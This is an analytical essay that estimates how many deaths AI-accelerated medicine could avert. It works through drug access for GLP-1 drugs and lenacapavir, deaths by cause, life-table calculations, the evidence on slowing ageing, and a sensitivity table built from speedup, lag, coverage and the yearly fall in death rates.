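GLP-1 drugs reach about 2 percent of people with obesity worldwide, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate in European Medical Journal's *Obesity care missing where demand is greatest, study shows*. The WHO has warned that even a rapid rise in production would supply fewer than 10 percent of the people who could benefit, according to FOX 13's *WHO calls for urgent action to expand access to GLP-1 obesity treatments*. A study of 99 countries estimated that about 799 million adults aged 25 to 64 were eligible, according to HealthDay's *More than one in four adults eligible for GLP-1 receptor agonists* (2026). Treating all of them at 2.4 milligrams a week would take about 100 tonnes of semaglutide a year, in more than 40 billion doses. Prices should fall as patents expire in Brazil, China, India and Turkey in 2026, but manufacturers will still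 have to fill enough injection pens.

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, shows how much faster delivery can be when companies and donors prepare early. In a 2024 trial of more than 5,000 young women and girls in Uganda and South Africa, nobody who received it caught HIV. Generic versions of new medicines normally take 5 to 10 years to reach developing countries (allAfrica, *A Historic Year for HIV Prevention. A Dangerous Year for HIV Funding*). The first generic lenacapavir arrived in Zambia on November 25, 2026, one year after the original reached sub-Saharan Africa (Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026). Gilead, which developed the drug, had licensed six generic manufacturers eight months before the drug was approved (WPXI, *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*). The generic should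 cost about $40 a year, compared with about $28,000 for the original (*Cost of new HIV prevention jab that has finally landed in Africa*).

Even so, only 189,000 people have had a first injection so far, about 1 percent of the 20 million that UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, wants to be using preventive HIV drugs by 2030. The Global Fund and the US government plan to reach at least three million people, or 15 percent of that goal, by the end of 2028.

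South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, began giving the injection at about 360 public clinics in June 2026. It had started 55,123 people by September 7, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), and 96,500 by the end of November. That is about 3,450 new users a week between those dates, or ten per clinic. At this rate, South Africa would need more than five years to start a million people, without counting repeat injections. Its regulator expects to register the first generic version in early 2027. New users also have to take two pills a day for the first two days, and generic pills are not yet available.

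Demand for Gilead's lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, has far exceeded supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026), so generics will probably speed up access. But delivering cheap doses also requires clinics that people trust. Green (2026), in *Did US aid cuts break precisely the things we need most*, asks whether South Africa can deliver the drug without the services that lost their American funding. A modelling study in *The Lancet HIV* estimated that cuts to international HIV funding could cause up to 2.9 million extra deaths by 2030, so deaths could rise even with a powerful new preventive drug.

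Amodei is right that most effective medicines eventually reach most patients in rich countries. His guess for the poorest countries is harder to support. None of the treatments in the table reached half of the people who needed it in those countries within ten years, and HIV treatment, probably the greatest success among them, took about twenty. He could answer that AI would plan the campaigns better, and he points to the eradication of smallpox. The worldwide campaign that eradicated it took only about ten years, which supports his view that good organisation can work fast. But that campaign began in 1967, about 170 years after Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796.

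Some new medicines would be easier to deliver than current ones. A malaria vaccine that protected people after one dose would reach more of them than drugs they have to take each time they fall ill. Mosquitoes that cannot carry the parasite would protect people without requiring them to do anything.

### Deaths that existing treatments could prevent

Five infectious diseases for which effective treatments already exist killed about 3.7 million people in the latest year with estimates.

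| Disease | What doctors can already use | Share of patients reached | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Several months of antibiotics | About 78% | 1.2 million |
| Hepatitis B | A vaccine, and pills for life | Under 10% of those eligible for treatment | 1.1 million |
| Malaria | Artemisinin-based drugs, nets and vaccines | Varies widely | 0.6 million |
| HIV | Daily pills | More than three quarters | 0.57 million |
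| Hepatitis C | A 12-week cure | 20% | 0.24 million |

Better delivery could not prevent all of these deaths. Hepatitis B pills suppress the virus without curing it, some tuberculosis resists the usual drugs, and treatment may come too late for someone whose liver is already failing.

The table also leaves out heart disease, cancer, childbirth and injuries. In a 2018 *Lancet* study, Kruk and colleagues made a broader estimate for 137 low- and middle-income countries. They compared patients' death rates from 61 conditions there with those in rich countries with strong health systems. After removing deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they attributed 8.6 million deaths in 2016 to a lack of good care. About 3.6 million of those who died had not used health care for their condition, and 5.0 million had received poor care.

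That is about 15 percent of all deaths worldwide that year, and not far below the roughly 10 million people who die of cancer each year. The estimate is old, and it includes deaths that no medicine would prevent, such as those caused by a lack of surgeons. It also leaves out rich countries, where many people with high blood pressure take no pills for it. Existing treatments could perhaps prevent 4 to 9 million deaths a year. The lower figure is close to the total for the five infections alone.

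New drugs would face the same obstacles as existing ones. Suppose a disease would kill a million people a year without treatment, and an existing drug prevents half of the deaths among those who take it but reaches only 20 percent of patients. That drug saves 100,000 people a year. If AI invented a perfect drug that reached the same 20 percent, it would save 200,000. Getting the old drug to 80 percent of patients would save 400,000.

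AI might therefore save many lives without discovering anything, and early uses suggest how. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, which is useful where there are no radiologists. In a 2025 study in Nairobi by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, covering nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, and patients did not report clearly better recovery.

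AI could also make it cheaper to find patients. About 0.6 percent of the world's population has hepatitis C, so health workers who tested people at random would need about 167 tests to find one infection. At $1 a test, finding each patient would cost more than the cure. If AI used health records to find groups with three times the average infection rate, the number of tests would fall to about 56.

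Advice and predictions cannot solve every delivery problem, however. Trefethen describes a child with malaria in rural Tanzania whose family lives far from a clinic, or who gets a fake drug because nobody checked the imports. The treatment has existed since the 1970s, and its ingredient costs pennies. Dattani doubts that AI will do much to build better clinics, though drones already carry medicines to some remote areas.

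### Whether the economy is too small

In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that the main limit is the size of the world economy rather than medical research. They claim the economy is too small to support treatments that would push lifespans past 120, such as tiny machines that repair cells or methods for regrowing whole tissues, because these would need materials, factories and skilled workers that do not yet exist. They expect AI to help most by doing every kind of work, including building the industries these treatments need.

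Their main example is the MRI scanner. No amount of medical research could have produced one in 1925, they argue, because a modern scanner needs several things that other industries had yet to develop:

- Superconducting magnets need liquid helium to keep them cold, and reliable supplies did not exist until the middle of the 20th century.
- Sensitive radio electronics, which pick up the faint signal from the body, were highly underdeveloped until the 1940s.
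- Affordable computers that could turn the signal into a picture arrived in the 1970s.

Barnett and colleagues' other example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it stayed largely in the laboratory until the 1940s, when wartime engineers learned to grow the mould on a huge scale. Barnett and colleagues credit this advance to expertise from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

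The MRI example is persuasive for complex technology, but the penicillin example is more mixed. For most of the 1930s, hardly anyone tried to purify the drug. A team at Oxford began working on it in 1939 and treated its first patient in 1941, and by D-Day in June 1944 American companies had made enough for the Allied armies. Cheap AI researchers could have shortened the years of neglect, but the scale-up took about three years and relied on existing industry and on governments that treated it as urgent.

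The world economy is easily large enough to pay for cheap, simple medicines, so low coverage comes from how countries share money, how they organise care and how many people seek it. Curing all 47 million people who now have hepatitis C would cost $4.7 billion at $100 each. Finding them would add $167 a person, bringing the total to about $12.5 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of annual world output. Lenacapavir for 20 million people would cost $800 million a year. Economic growth would still help if it reached poorer countries, because a richer country can pay for its own clinics without relying on foreign aid. Amodei notes that income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States.

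The argument applies better to treatments that need a lot of skilled work for each patient. Trefethen points out that an MRI scan costs about $1,000 and a PET scan, which tracks a radioactive tracer through the body, about $5,000. Someone has to pay for the machine and the staff even if nobody makes a profit. He also thinks complicated, personalised medicine will reach many people only in a larger economy.

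Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It builds training environments for AI systems that automate software engineering, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. If the main obstacle to longer lives is the size of the economy, a company that automates ordinary work can claim to do more for health than one that designs drugs. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the essay gives two historical examples and doesn't estimate how large the economy would have to be.

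Amodei's timetable of 5 to 10 years depends partly on how large an economy the most advanced treatments would need, and that number is missing. If they needed a world economy ten times larger than today's, reaching it would take about 78 years at 3 percent growth a year. At 20 percent, which Amodei calls a dream scenario for developing countries, it would take nearly 13 years, still longer than his timetable.

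## Which deaths new medicine could postpone

Even if every new treatment reached everyone who needed it, the number of lives saved would depend on what people die of, how old they are and what would kill them next. A cure for a childhood disease can add 70 years to a life, while a cure for a disease of 85-year-olds may add only a few.

### What people die of, and at what age

About 61 million people died in 2023, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). The table lists the seven largest causes and describes roughly what existing drugs can do and what new ones would have to achieve.

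| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | What doctors can use now | What a new drug would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease from blocked arteries | 9.5 million | Blood-pressure pills, statins | Clear arteries or repair heart muscle |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | Blood-pressure pills, drugs against clots | Protect or repair the brain |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 3.6 million | Inhalers, which mostly ease symptoms | Stop the loss of lung tissue |
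| Pneumonia and similar infections | 2.7 million | Vaccines, antibiotics | Protect very old people, who respond weakly to vaccines |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2.1 million | Drugs that slow early Alzheimer's slightly | Prevent or halt the disease |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | Insulin, GLP-1 drugs | Restore the body's control of blood sugar |
| Lung cancer | 1.8 million | Surgery if caught early, immunotherapy | Cure it after it has spread |

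Effective drugs already exist for heart disease, stroke, pneumonia and diabetes, which together kill 21 million people a year. But these drugs would not prevent all of those deaths even if every patient received them. A statin and a blood-pressure pill each typically cut the risk of a heart attack or stroke by about a fifth, so a person who takes both still has nearly two thirds of the original risk.

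Dementia, COPD and lung cancer kill another 7.5 million people a year. New drugs matter more for these diseases, although less smoking would also prevent most lung cancer and many cases of COPD. Injuries, including those from road crashes, suicide and violence, kill about 4.4 million people a year, and drugs can do little about them.

The figures for individual causes are less certain than the total. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026*, meaningful information on the cause exists for only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths. Researchers use models to estimate the causes of the rest, and the gaps in the data are widest in poor countries.

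Which deaths new medicine could postpone depends as much on age as on cause. About 4.67 million children under five died in 2023, roughly 8 percent of all deaths, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy*. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) puts the average age at death at 80.9 for women in high-income countries and 38.0 for women in sub-Saharan Africa, where deaths in childhood lower the average.

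As fewer people die young, deaths are shifting to older ages. People aged 80 or over made up 17 percent of deaths in 1995, and the UN expects them to make up more than half by the late 2050s. New medicine will therefore increasingly treat people who have several diseases at once.

### Removing one cause of death

A life table shows how many people in an imaginary group are still alive at each age. Researchers estimate the value of a cure by setting the death rate from one disease to zero and recalculating the table with all other death rates unchanged. The people saved from that disease can still die of other causes, which statisticians call competing causes of death.

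The next table does this for 1,000 people aged 60 and a cure for cancer. The death rates are illustrative but roughly realistic. For each decade of life, the calculation is

chance of surviving without cancer = (chance of surviving now)^(1 − cancer's share of deaths)

| Age | Chance of dying in the decade | Cancer's share of those deaths | Alive at the start | Chance of dying without cancer | Alive at the start without cancer |
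|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 15% | 36% | 1,000 | 9.9% | 1,000 |
| 70–79 | 35% | 30% | 850 | 26.0% | 901 |
| 80–89 | 70% | 18% | 553 | 62.7% | 667 |
| 90 and over | 100% | not removed | 166 | 100% | 248 |

Currently, 35 percent of the group die in their seventies, and cancer causes 30 percent of those deaths. Without cancer, 26 percent would still die in their seventies. This is more than the 24.5 percent left after subtracting the cancer deaths, because some of the people saved from cancer would die of something else before they turned 80.

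This estimate assumes that people who die in a given decade of life live through half of it on average, and that those who reach 90 live four more years. The group then lives 20,500 years in total with cancer deaths and 22,900 without them, so life expectancy at 60 rises by 2.4 years, from 20.5 to 22.9.

Without the cure, about 213 of the 1,000 would have died of cancer before 90. They gain about 11 years each, but the other 787 gain nothing, so the average gain is small.

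Published calculations for real populations give similar results. The table uses three papers: *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* (Liangshan, south-west China), *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* (Japan) and *Contributions of major smoking-related diseases to reduction in life expectancy* (Chinese cities).

| Population | Years added by removing cancer | Years added by removing heart or vascular disease |
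|---|---|---|
| Liangshan, 2020, at birth | 1.8 | 2.8 (heart disease only) |
| Japan, 1995, at birth | 3.8 for men, 2.8 for women | not given |
| Urban Chinese men aged 35 who don't smoke | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Urban Chinese men aged 35 who smoke | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Smokers gain less than non-smokers from removing vascular disease, because they are more likely to die soon of cancer or lung disease instead. The Japanese figures show the same effect over time. Removing cancer would have added only 2.0 years to men's life expectancy in 1965, but almost twice as much in 1995, because fewer people were dying of other causes and more lived long enough to get cancer.

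Partly reducing deaths from a disease adds much less to life expectancy than eliminating them. *The economic benefits of reducing cardiovascular disease mortality in Quebec, Canada* estimates that a 25 percent cut in cardiovascular deaths would add about 0.3 years to life expectancy at 65. Prevention can add as much as a cure. Eliminating 51 risk factors, including smoking and high blood pressure, would add 6.3 years for Canadian men and 5.1 for women, according to *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada*.

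The gain can be far larger when a disease kills the young. HIV and tuberculosis were at their worst in one rural district of South Africa between 2004 and 2007. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* reports that removing both would have added 10 years to life expectancy at age 15 for men and 14.7 for women. By 2017–2018, after deaths from both had fallen, removing them would have added about three years.

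All these figures are calculated as if people saved from one disease were otherwise as healthy as others their age. Many are less healthy, because the smoking, obesity or frailty that contributed to that disease also raises their risk of others, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, warns against treating such calculations as forecasts.

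### Why slowing ageing would add more

The risks of heart disease, cancer, dementia, pneumonia and fatal falls all rise steeply with age. A drug that slowed ageing itself would lower all these risks together, so people it saved from one cause of death would be less likely to die of another soon after.

The next table compares cures with slower ageing for a 50-year-old. It assumes that 1.5 percent of 65-year-olds die within a year and that the risk of death doubles every eight years. It also assumes that cancer causes a sixth of deaths at every age and cardiovascular disease a third. *Heart Disease Remains Top Killer Worldwide* (2025) reports a similar share for cardiovascular disease. Slowing ageing by half means that the risk of death doubles every 16 years from age 50.

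| Change | Further years expected at 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | |
| Cure all cancer | 32.4 | 1.9 |
| Cure all cardiovascular disease | 34.7 | 4.2 |
| Cure both | 37.7 | 7.2 |
| Slow ageing by 20 percent | 35.4 | 4.8 |
| Slow ageing by half | 47.6 | 17.0 |

Curing both diseases would raise life expectancy by more than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, because people saved from one disease could no longer die of the other. But slowing ageing by a fifth would do more than curing all cardiovascular disease, and slowing it by half would do more than twice as much as curing both diseases. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, a figure used in some arguments about AI risk.

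### The evidence in people

By late 2026, no trial had shown that a drug slows ageing in people, and a direct test would take years. The best results come from mice. In 2009 American researchers reported that rapamycin, a drug used to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, extended the lives of mice by roughly a tenth even when treatment began late in life. In 2025 a European group reported that combining rapamycin with a cancer drug extended the lives of mice by about 30 percent.

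However, laboratory mice die mostly of cancer, and both drugs suppress tumours. Part of the gain may therefore come from delaying cancer, which would lengthen human lives much less.

Human trials so far have been small or have measured something other than lifespan:

- **Eating less.** In the CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy adults tried to cut their calories by 25 percent for two years and managed about 12 percent. One blood test that estimates the pace of ageing showed a slowing of 2 to 3 percent. Two other tests that estimate biological age found no effect.
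- **Rapamycin.** In the PEARL trial, just over a hundred people completed 48 weeks on a low weekly dose or a placebo. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain.
- **Semaglutide.** In the SELECT trial, 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight received the drug or a placebo, and researchers followed them for an average of more than three years. Deaths from all causes were 19 percent lower in the treated group, and deaths from infections fell as well as deaths from heart disease.
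- **Reprogramming cells.** In January 2026 the FDA cleared the company Life Biosciences to begin a first trial of a gene therapy meant to return old cells to a younger state. The trial treats damaged optic nerves and mainly tests safety.

SELECT is the most impressive of these because it counted deaths and found fewer from several causes. But its participants were overweight and already ill, so it does not show what the drug would do for people without those problems. If the 19 percent reduction in the death rate lasted for the rest of the participants' lives, they would live about two and a half years longer.

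Amodei thinks progress probably depends most on a reliable biomarker of human ageing, one that would still track ageing after researchers design drugs to change the biomarker. The blood test in CALERIE is an early candidate, but nobody has shown that a drug that improves the result also makes people live longer. Showing this would take trials of drugs that do slow ageing, the kind of evidence that bone density needed.

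### Whether lifespan could double again

Amodei's case for a lifespan of about 150 years rests partly on the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. He concedes that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but argues that any smooth trend in something complex combines very different parts, and that human science would probably find some way to continue this one. At Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if one believes doubling the lifespan would take 100 years without AI, then doing it in 5 to 10 years with AI is "not at all crazy".

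The weak point in the argument is the assumption that life expectancy would take 100 years to double without AI. Ramge's *The End of Aging as We Know It* attributes the past gain mainly to fewer deaths among infants and from infectious diseases. Older Americans gained much less. US life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 in 1900 to 77 in 2000, while the remaining life expectancy of a 65-year-old rose from about 12 years to 18. A 65-year-old could therefore expect to live to about 77 in 1900 and 83 in 2000, an increase of only about 8 percent.

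Rich countries cannot repeat the gain that came from reducing child deaths, since very few children there now die. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated that preventing every death before age 50 in the United States would add only about 3.5 years to life expectancy.

The trend in life expectancy also does not clearly point to 150. Life expectancy rose from 40 to 75, a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would give 110. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that life expectancy in the longest-lived country had risen by about 2.5 years per decade since 1840, a rate that would add about 25 years in a century. Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that progress in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122 in 1997, and nobody has since come within two years of her age.

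Reaching 150 through cures alone would require death rates at every age to fall by a factor of more than 600. Halving the death rate at every age adds about eight years, because each person then has the risk of someone eight years younger. Adding 75 years therefore takes more than nine halvings. The alternative is to slow ageing by about 70 percent from age 30 onwards, so that the risk of dying doubles every 27 years instead of about every eight.

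Slowing ageing enough to double the human lifespan may still be possible. Amodei points out that some turtles live for 200 years, so animal bodies can last much longer than human ones do. But a doubling would require a new kind of treatment, and the past century offers no evidence of how long researchers would need to find one.

### How fast medicine has lowered death rates

The speedup factor S multiplies r, the percentage by which new medicine lowers death rates at any given age each year without powerful AI. If r is 0.5 percent, a year of medical progress leaves a 70-year-old's risk of dying 0.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

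Total death rates have fallen faster than that, but for many reasons. From 1950 to 2023 the world's age-adjusted death rate fell by 66.6 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year. Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*, found that in the 2010s death rates fell by 3.6 percent a year for children under 15, but by only 0.8 percent a year for people aged 70 and over, who now account for most deaths.

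The pace also varies by disease. Between 2000 and 2019 the age-adjusted death rate worldwide fell by 27 percent for cardiovascular disease (about 1.7 percent a year) and 16 percent for cancer (about 0.9 percent a year), according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2023*. Amodei's figure of 2 percent a year for cancer is about twice the world average. At the average pace, the 95 percent fall he predicts would take more than 300 years without AI.

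Income, sanitation, safer roads and less smoking explain much of the decline, and researchers disagree widely about how much medicine contributed. Most of them give medicine's share as years of life expectancy. Since halving death rates adds about eight years, each year of added life expectancy corresponds to a fall of about 8.7 percent, so

r ≈ 8.7% × years of life expectancy gained from medicine / calendar years

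| Estimate | Place and period | Gain credited to medicine | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buxbaum and colleagues (2020), drugs only | United States, 1990–2015 | 1.2 of 3.3 years | 0.4% |
| Buxbaum and colleagues, all medical care | United States, 1990–2015 | 1.6 of 3.3 years | 0.55% |
| Bunker (1990s), all medical care | United States, from 1950 | About 3.5 of 7 years | About 0.7% |
| Lichtenberg (2014), new drugs | 30 countries, 2000–2009 | 1.3 of 1.7 years | 1.2% |

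The figure for cancer is lower. Goddard and colleagues estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for 80 percent of the deaths averted from five major cancers in the United States between 1975 and 2020, and better treatment for 20 percent. If treatment also accounted for a fifth of the worldwide fall in the cancer death rate, it lowered that rate by only about 0.2 percent a year.

Lichtenberg's estimate is probably too high. He compared countries that adopted new drugs at different speeds, and countries that adopt drugs quickly may also improve their hospitals or public health. His 1.2 percent also exceeds the 0.8 percent yearly fall among people aged 70 and over, which would mean that everything else combined was making their health worse.

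Chang and colleagues found that death rates among Americans aged 15 to 69 rose in the 2010s, while medicine continued to improve. Medicine can therefore have a larger effect than the overall trend suggests if drug overdoses or obesity are raising death rates at the same time.

A reasonable central estimate for r is 0.5 percent a year, with a range of 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The central estimate may be slightly high for new medicine alone, because the American estimates also count wider use of older treatments. The central estimate also reflects drugs that researchers discovered years or decades before they reached most patients.

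If medical progress lowered death rates by 0.5 percent a year, a century of it would lower them by about 39 percent and add about six years to life expectancy. Even at 1.2 percent a year, it would add about 14 years. Speeding up such progress tenfold would therefore fall far short of doubling the human lifespan, unless AI also found a way to slow ageing.

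## Building an estimate of deaths averted

How many deaths AI could postpone depends on how much it speeds up medical progress, how long patients wait for the first gains, and how many people the new treatments reach. Proposed figures for the speedup range from less than twofold to tenfold, partly because they measure different things.

### What the proposed speedups measure

Amodei's tenfold figure is about research. He suggests picturing a century of progress by asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. The number of lives saved would depend on which diseases the new tools work against. Doctors still use CAR-T mainly for blood cancers, which cause a small share of all deaths.

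Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current AI could speed up a research project that ends in a publication about twofold, and that a far more capable system could speed it up about tenfold. They left out changes that are hard to quantify, such as replacing experiments with simulations or using AI to cut the number of experiments, so the speedup could exceed tenfold. Because the estimates stop at publication, the twofold figure does not forecast how much sooner patients would benefit.

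OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs. The 20 percent cut in trial time that it cites would shorten this to about 6.6 years, a 1.25-fold speedup. If the hopes of the head of Novartis were met, 50 percent more drugs would be approved.

The best available figures on health come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In June and July 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of experts what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 in 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

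A gain of 16 years instead of six implies a speedup of 2.7. Deaths from the three infections would fall by 6 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, a speedup of 3.9. Neither ratio is exactly S, because the slow scenario also includes some AI, and because income and health systems affect both forecasts. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about the three infections in the near term, and blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

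The estimate also depends on the baseline. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. If AI progress is rapid, experts expect it to rise by another 16 years in the 77 years to 2100, which is only 1.2 times the past pace.

| Source | Speedup | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | About 10 | Research, extended to health | Judgement about talent and discoveries |
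| Hebenstreit and colleagues | About 2 with current AI, 10 with a far better system | Length of a research project | Published speedups of single tasks |
| OpenAI | About 1.25 | Time in clinical development | An outside analysis |
| Head of Novartis | 1.5 | Number of approvals | An executive's hope |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2.7 or 3.9 | Health | Median expert forecasts, rapid against slow AI |

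The figures get smaller from research to approvals, as expected if trials hold back much of the gain. The health figures are higher than the approval figures, but they cover many more years and include effects of AI outside medicine.

Barnett and colleagues, who expect those wider effects to matter most, give no speedup for medicine. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects advanced economies to be growing by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At that pace, an economy takes 47 years to grow tenfold. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent growth, which would cut the time to 24 years or less.

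### Obstacles that intelligence may not remove

Trefethen and Dattani, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, follow a drug's path step by step and conclude that AI will not help cure all disease within about a decade. Demis Hassabis has said that it might. The table lists the obstacles Trefethen and Dattani discuss and the part of the estimate each one would mainly affect.

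| Obstacle | Where AI could help | What would remain | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the disease | Connecting scattered findings | Missing measurements, especially in the brain | Speedup |
| Finding a drug | Designing proteins, finding new uses for old drugs | Getting the drug to the right tissue | Speedup |
| Animal and laboratory models | Simulated cells | Experiments to check the simulations | Speedup |
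| Proof that the drug works | Trial design and recruitment | Long waits for slow diseases or the next outbreak | Lag |
| Biomarkers | Combining existing research | Trials to show that changing the marker helps patients | Lag |
| Safety | Predicting how the liver handles drugs and how drugs interact | Large numbers of people to reveal rare harms | Lag |
| Manufacturing | Better use of drugs that are already cheap to make | The cost of complex new treatments | Coverage |
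| Delivery | Advice for patients and planners | Clinics, staff and insurance | Coverage |
| Funding | Little | Weak profits from antibiotics and diseases of the poor | Speedup and coverage |
| Trust and ambition | Information that people believe | Political will | Coverage |

Trefethen thinks safety data will be harder to shortcut than evidence of benefit, particularly for preventive drugs, which healthy people take. Drug companies also own much of the data that could help predict harm. He calls trust the "biggest wild card", because AI could improve or damage the information people receive.

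He nonetheless considers himself more hopeful than the average scientist. He expects sudden jumps in some parts of research, as happened with proteins, and says that AI systems that can reason with one another as scientists could bring progress that is hard to predict. But he argues that manufacturing, delivery and the neglect of unprofitable diseases would remain obstacles even then, because overcoming them depends more on money and effort than on intelligence.

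### The formula

The estimate starts from five numbers. D is the number of deaths a year, about 61 million. The yearly fall in death rates due to new medicine, r, is about 0.5 percent, with a range of 0.2 to 1.2 percent. S is the speedup, L the lag and c the coverage. For any year t after powerful AI arrives, once the lag has passed:

extra deaths averted = c × D × [exp(−rt) − exp(−r(t + (S − 1)(t − L)))]

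The function exp(−x) gives the fraction left after a steady decline. The calculation has four steps, shown here for the tenth year with a tenfold speedup and a lag of five years:

1. Without powerful AI, ten years of ordinary progress leave exp(−0.05), or 95.1 percent, of the original deaths. That is 58.0 million.
2. With it, medicine has made ten ordinary years of progress plus nine extra years for each of the five since the lag ended, or 55 years in total.
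3. Fifty-five years of progress leave exp(−0.275), or 76.0 percent, of the original deaths. That is 46.3 million.
4. The difference is 11.7 million deaths in that year. If the new treatments reach only 60 percent as many people as they could, it falls to 7.0 million.

The totals below, in millions of deaths, sum the differences over the first 20 years, assuming full coverage and r = 0.5 percent. They illustrate how the inputs combine and are not a forecast.

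| Speedup | No lag | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 107 | 61 | 27 |
| 5 | 201 | 116 | 53 |
| 10 | 390 | 232 | 109 |

Without powerful AI, about 1.16 billion people would die over the same 20 years. A tenfold speedup with no lag would therefore avert a third of all deaths, and a twofold speedup after ten years would avert about 1 percent.

If medicine lowers death rates by 1 percent a year, which is near the top of the range, the tenfold speedup would avert 578 million deaths with no lag and 176 million with a ten-year lag. The twofold speedup would avert 100 million with no lag and 25 million with a ten-year lag. Doubling the annual percentage reduction less than doubles the deaths averted, because each further percentage cut applies to a smaller number of deaths.

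### Choosing the lag

With today's methods, the lag would be about ten years. Insilico took less than 30 months to get from choosing a target to Phase I, according to OpenAI, and a median clinical development time of 8.3 years would bring the total to almost 11 years. If AI shortened clinical development by a fifth, the total would be about nine years. Three one-year rounds of learning in patients, followed by an ordinary Phase III trial and review, would take nearly eight years. If trials took one year and everything else went quickly, as Amodei hopes, the lag could be about two years.

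The lag could be longer for the diseases of old age. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that researchers can collect much of the data on these diseases only as fast as people age. That argument is strongest for preventing diseases that take decades to appear and weaker for treating people who are already ill, because their condition can change within months.

New uses for old drugs could arrive sooner, since companies already know how to make them and have tested them in people. But finding and approving a new use can still take decades, as Dattani's account of xanomeline shows. In the 1990s researchers tested the drug against Alzheimer's disease and noticed that it reduced hallucinations and delusions. They then tried it for schizophrenia but shelved it because it caused vomiting and stomach pain. It acted on similar receptors in the brain and the gut. Other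 researchers later combined it with trospium, which blocks its effect outside the brain, and the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024.

An AI that had read the early results might have suggested combining xanomeline with trospium years earlier. Researchers would still have had to test the combination in patients, but they would not have had to start from a new molecule. Such drugs are often cheap pills, so more people could get them. It is less clear how many deaths they would postpone, and xanomeline with trospium was approved for a condition that is seldom fatal in itself.

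### Lower coverage

Most estimates of r come from the United States, where new drugs reach many patients but not all, so these estimates already reflect incomplete coverage. To avoid counting that shortfall twice, coverage c should be 1 where new treatments spread as widely as past drugs did in the United States, and lower where they spread less.

High-income countries account for about a fifth of the world's deaths. If c is 1 there and 0.5 everywhere else, in line with Amodei's guess that half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries, the world average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If c elsewhere were only 0.2, about the share of eligible people the modern hepatitis C cure has reached, the average would be 0.36.

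For a threefold speedup after an eight-year lag, the estimate is 39 million deaths averted in 20 years with full coverage, 23 million with c = 0.6, and 14 million with c = 0.36.

Slow uptake can reduce the number of deaths averted as much as incomplete uptake can. If each new treatment spread at a steady rate and took ten years to reach everyone, the estimate would fall from 39 million to roughly 16 million, because many of the treatments would still be spreading when the 20 years ended.

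### Which input matters most

The next table starts from that middle case (S = 3, L = 8 years, r = 0.5 percent and c = 0.6), which gives 23 million. Each row changes only one input. The threefold speedup is a judgement, and it lies between the twofold figure for research projects with current AI and the higher of the two ratios from the expert survey.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Deaths averted in 20 years |
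|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 3 | 2 to 10 | 12 to 92 million |
| Lag | 8 years | 12 to 2 years | 10 to 52 million |
| Yearly fall in death rates | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% | 10 to 48 million |
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.36 to 1 | 14 to 39 million |

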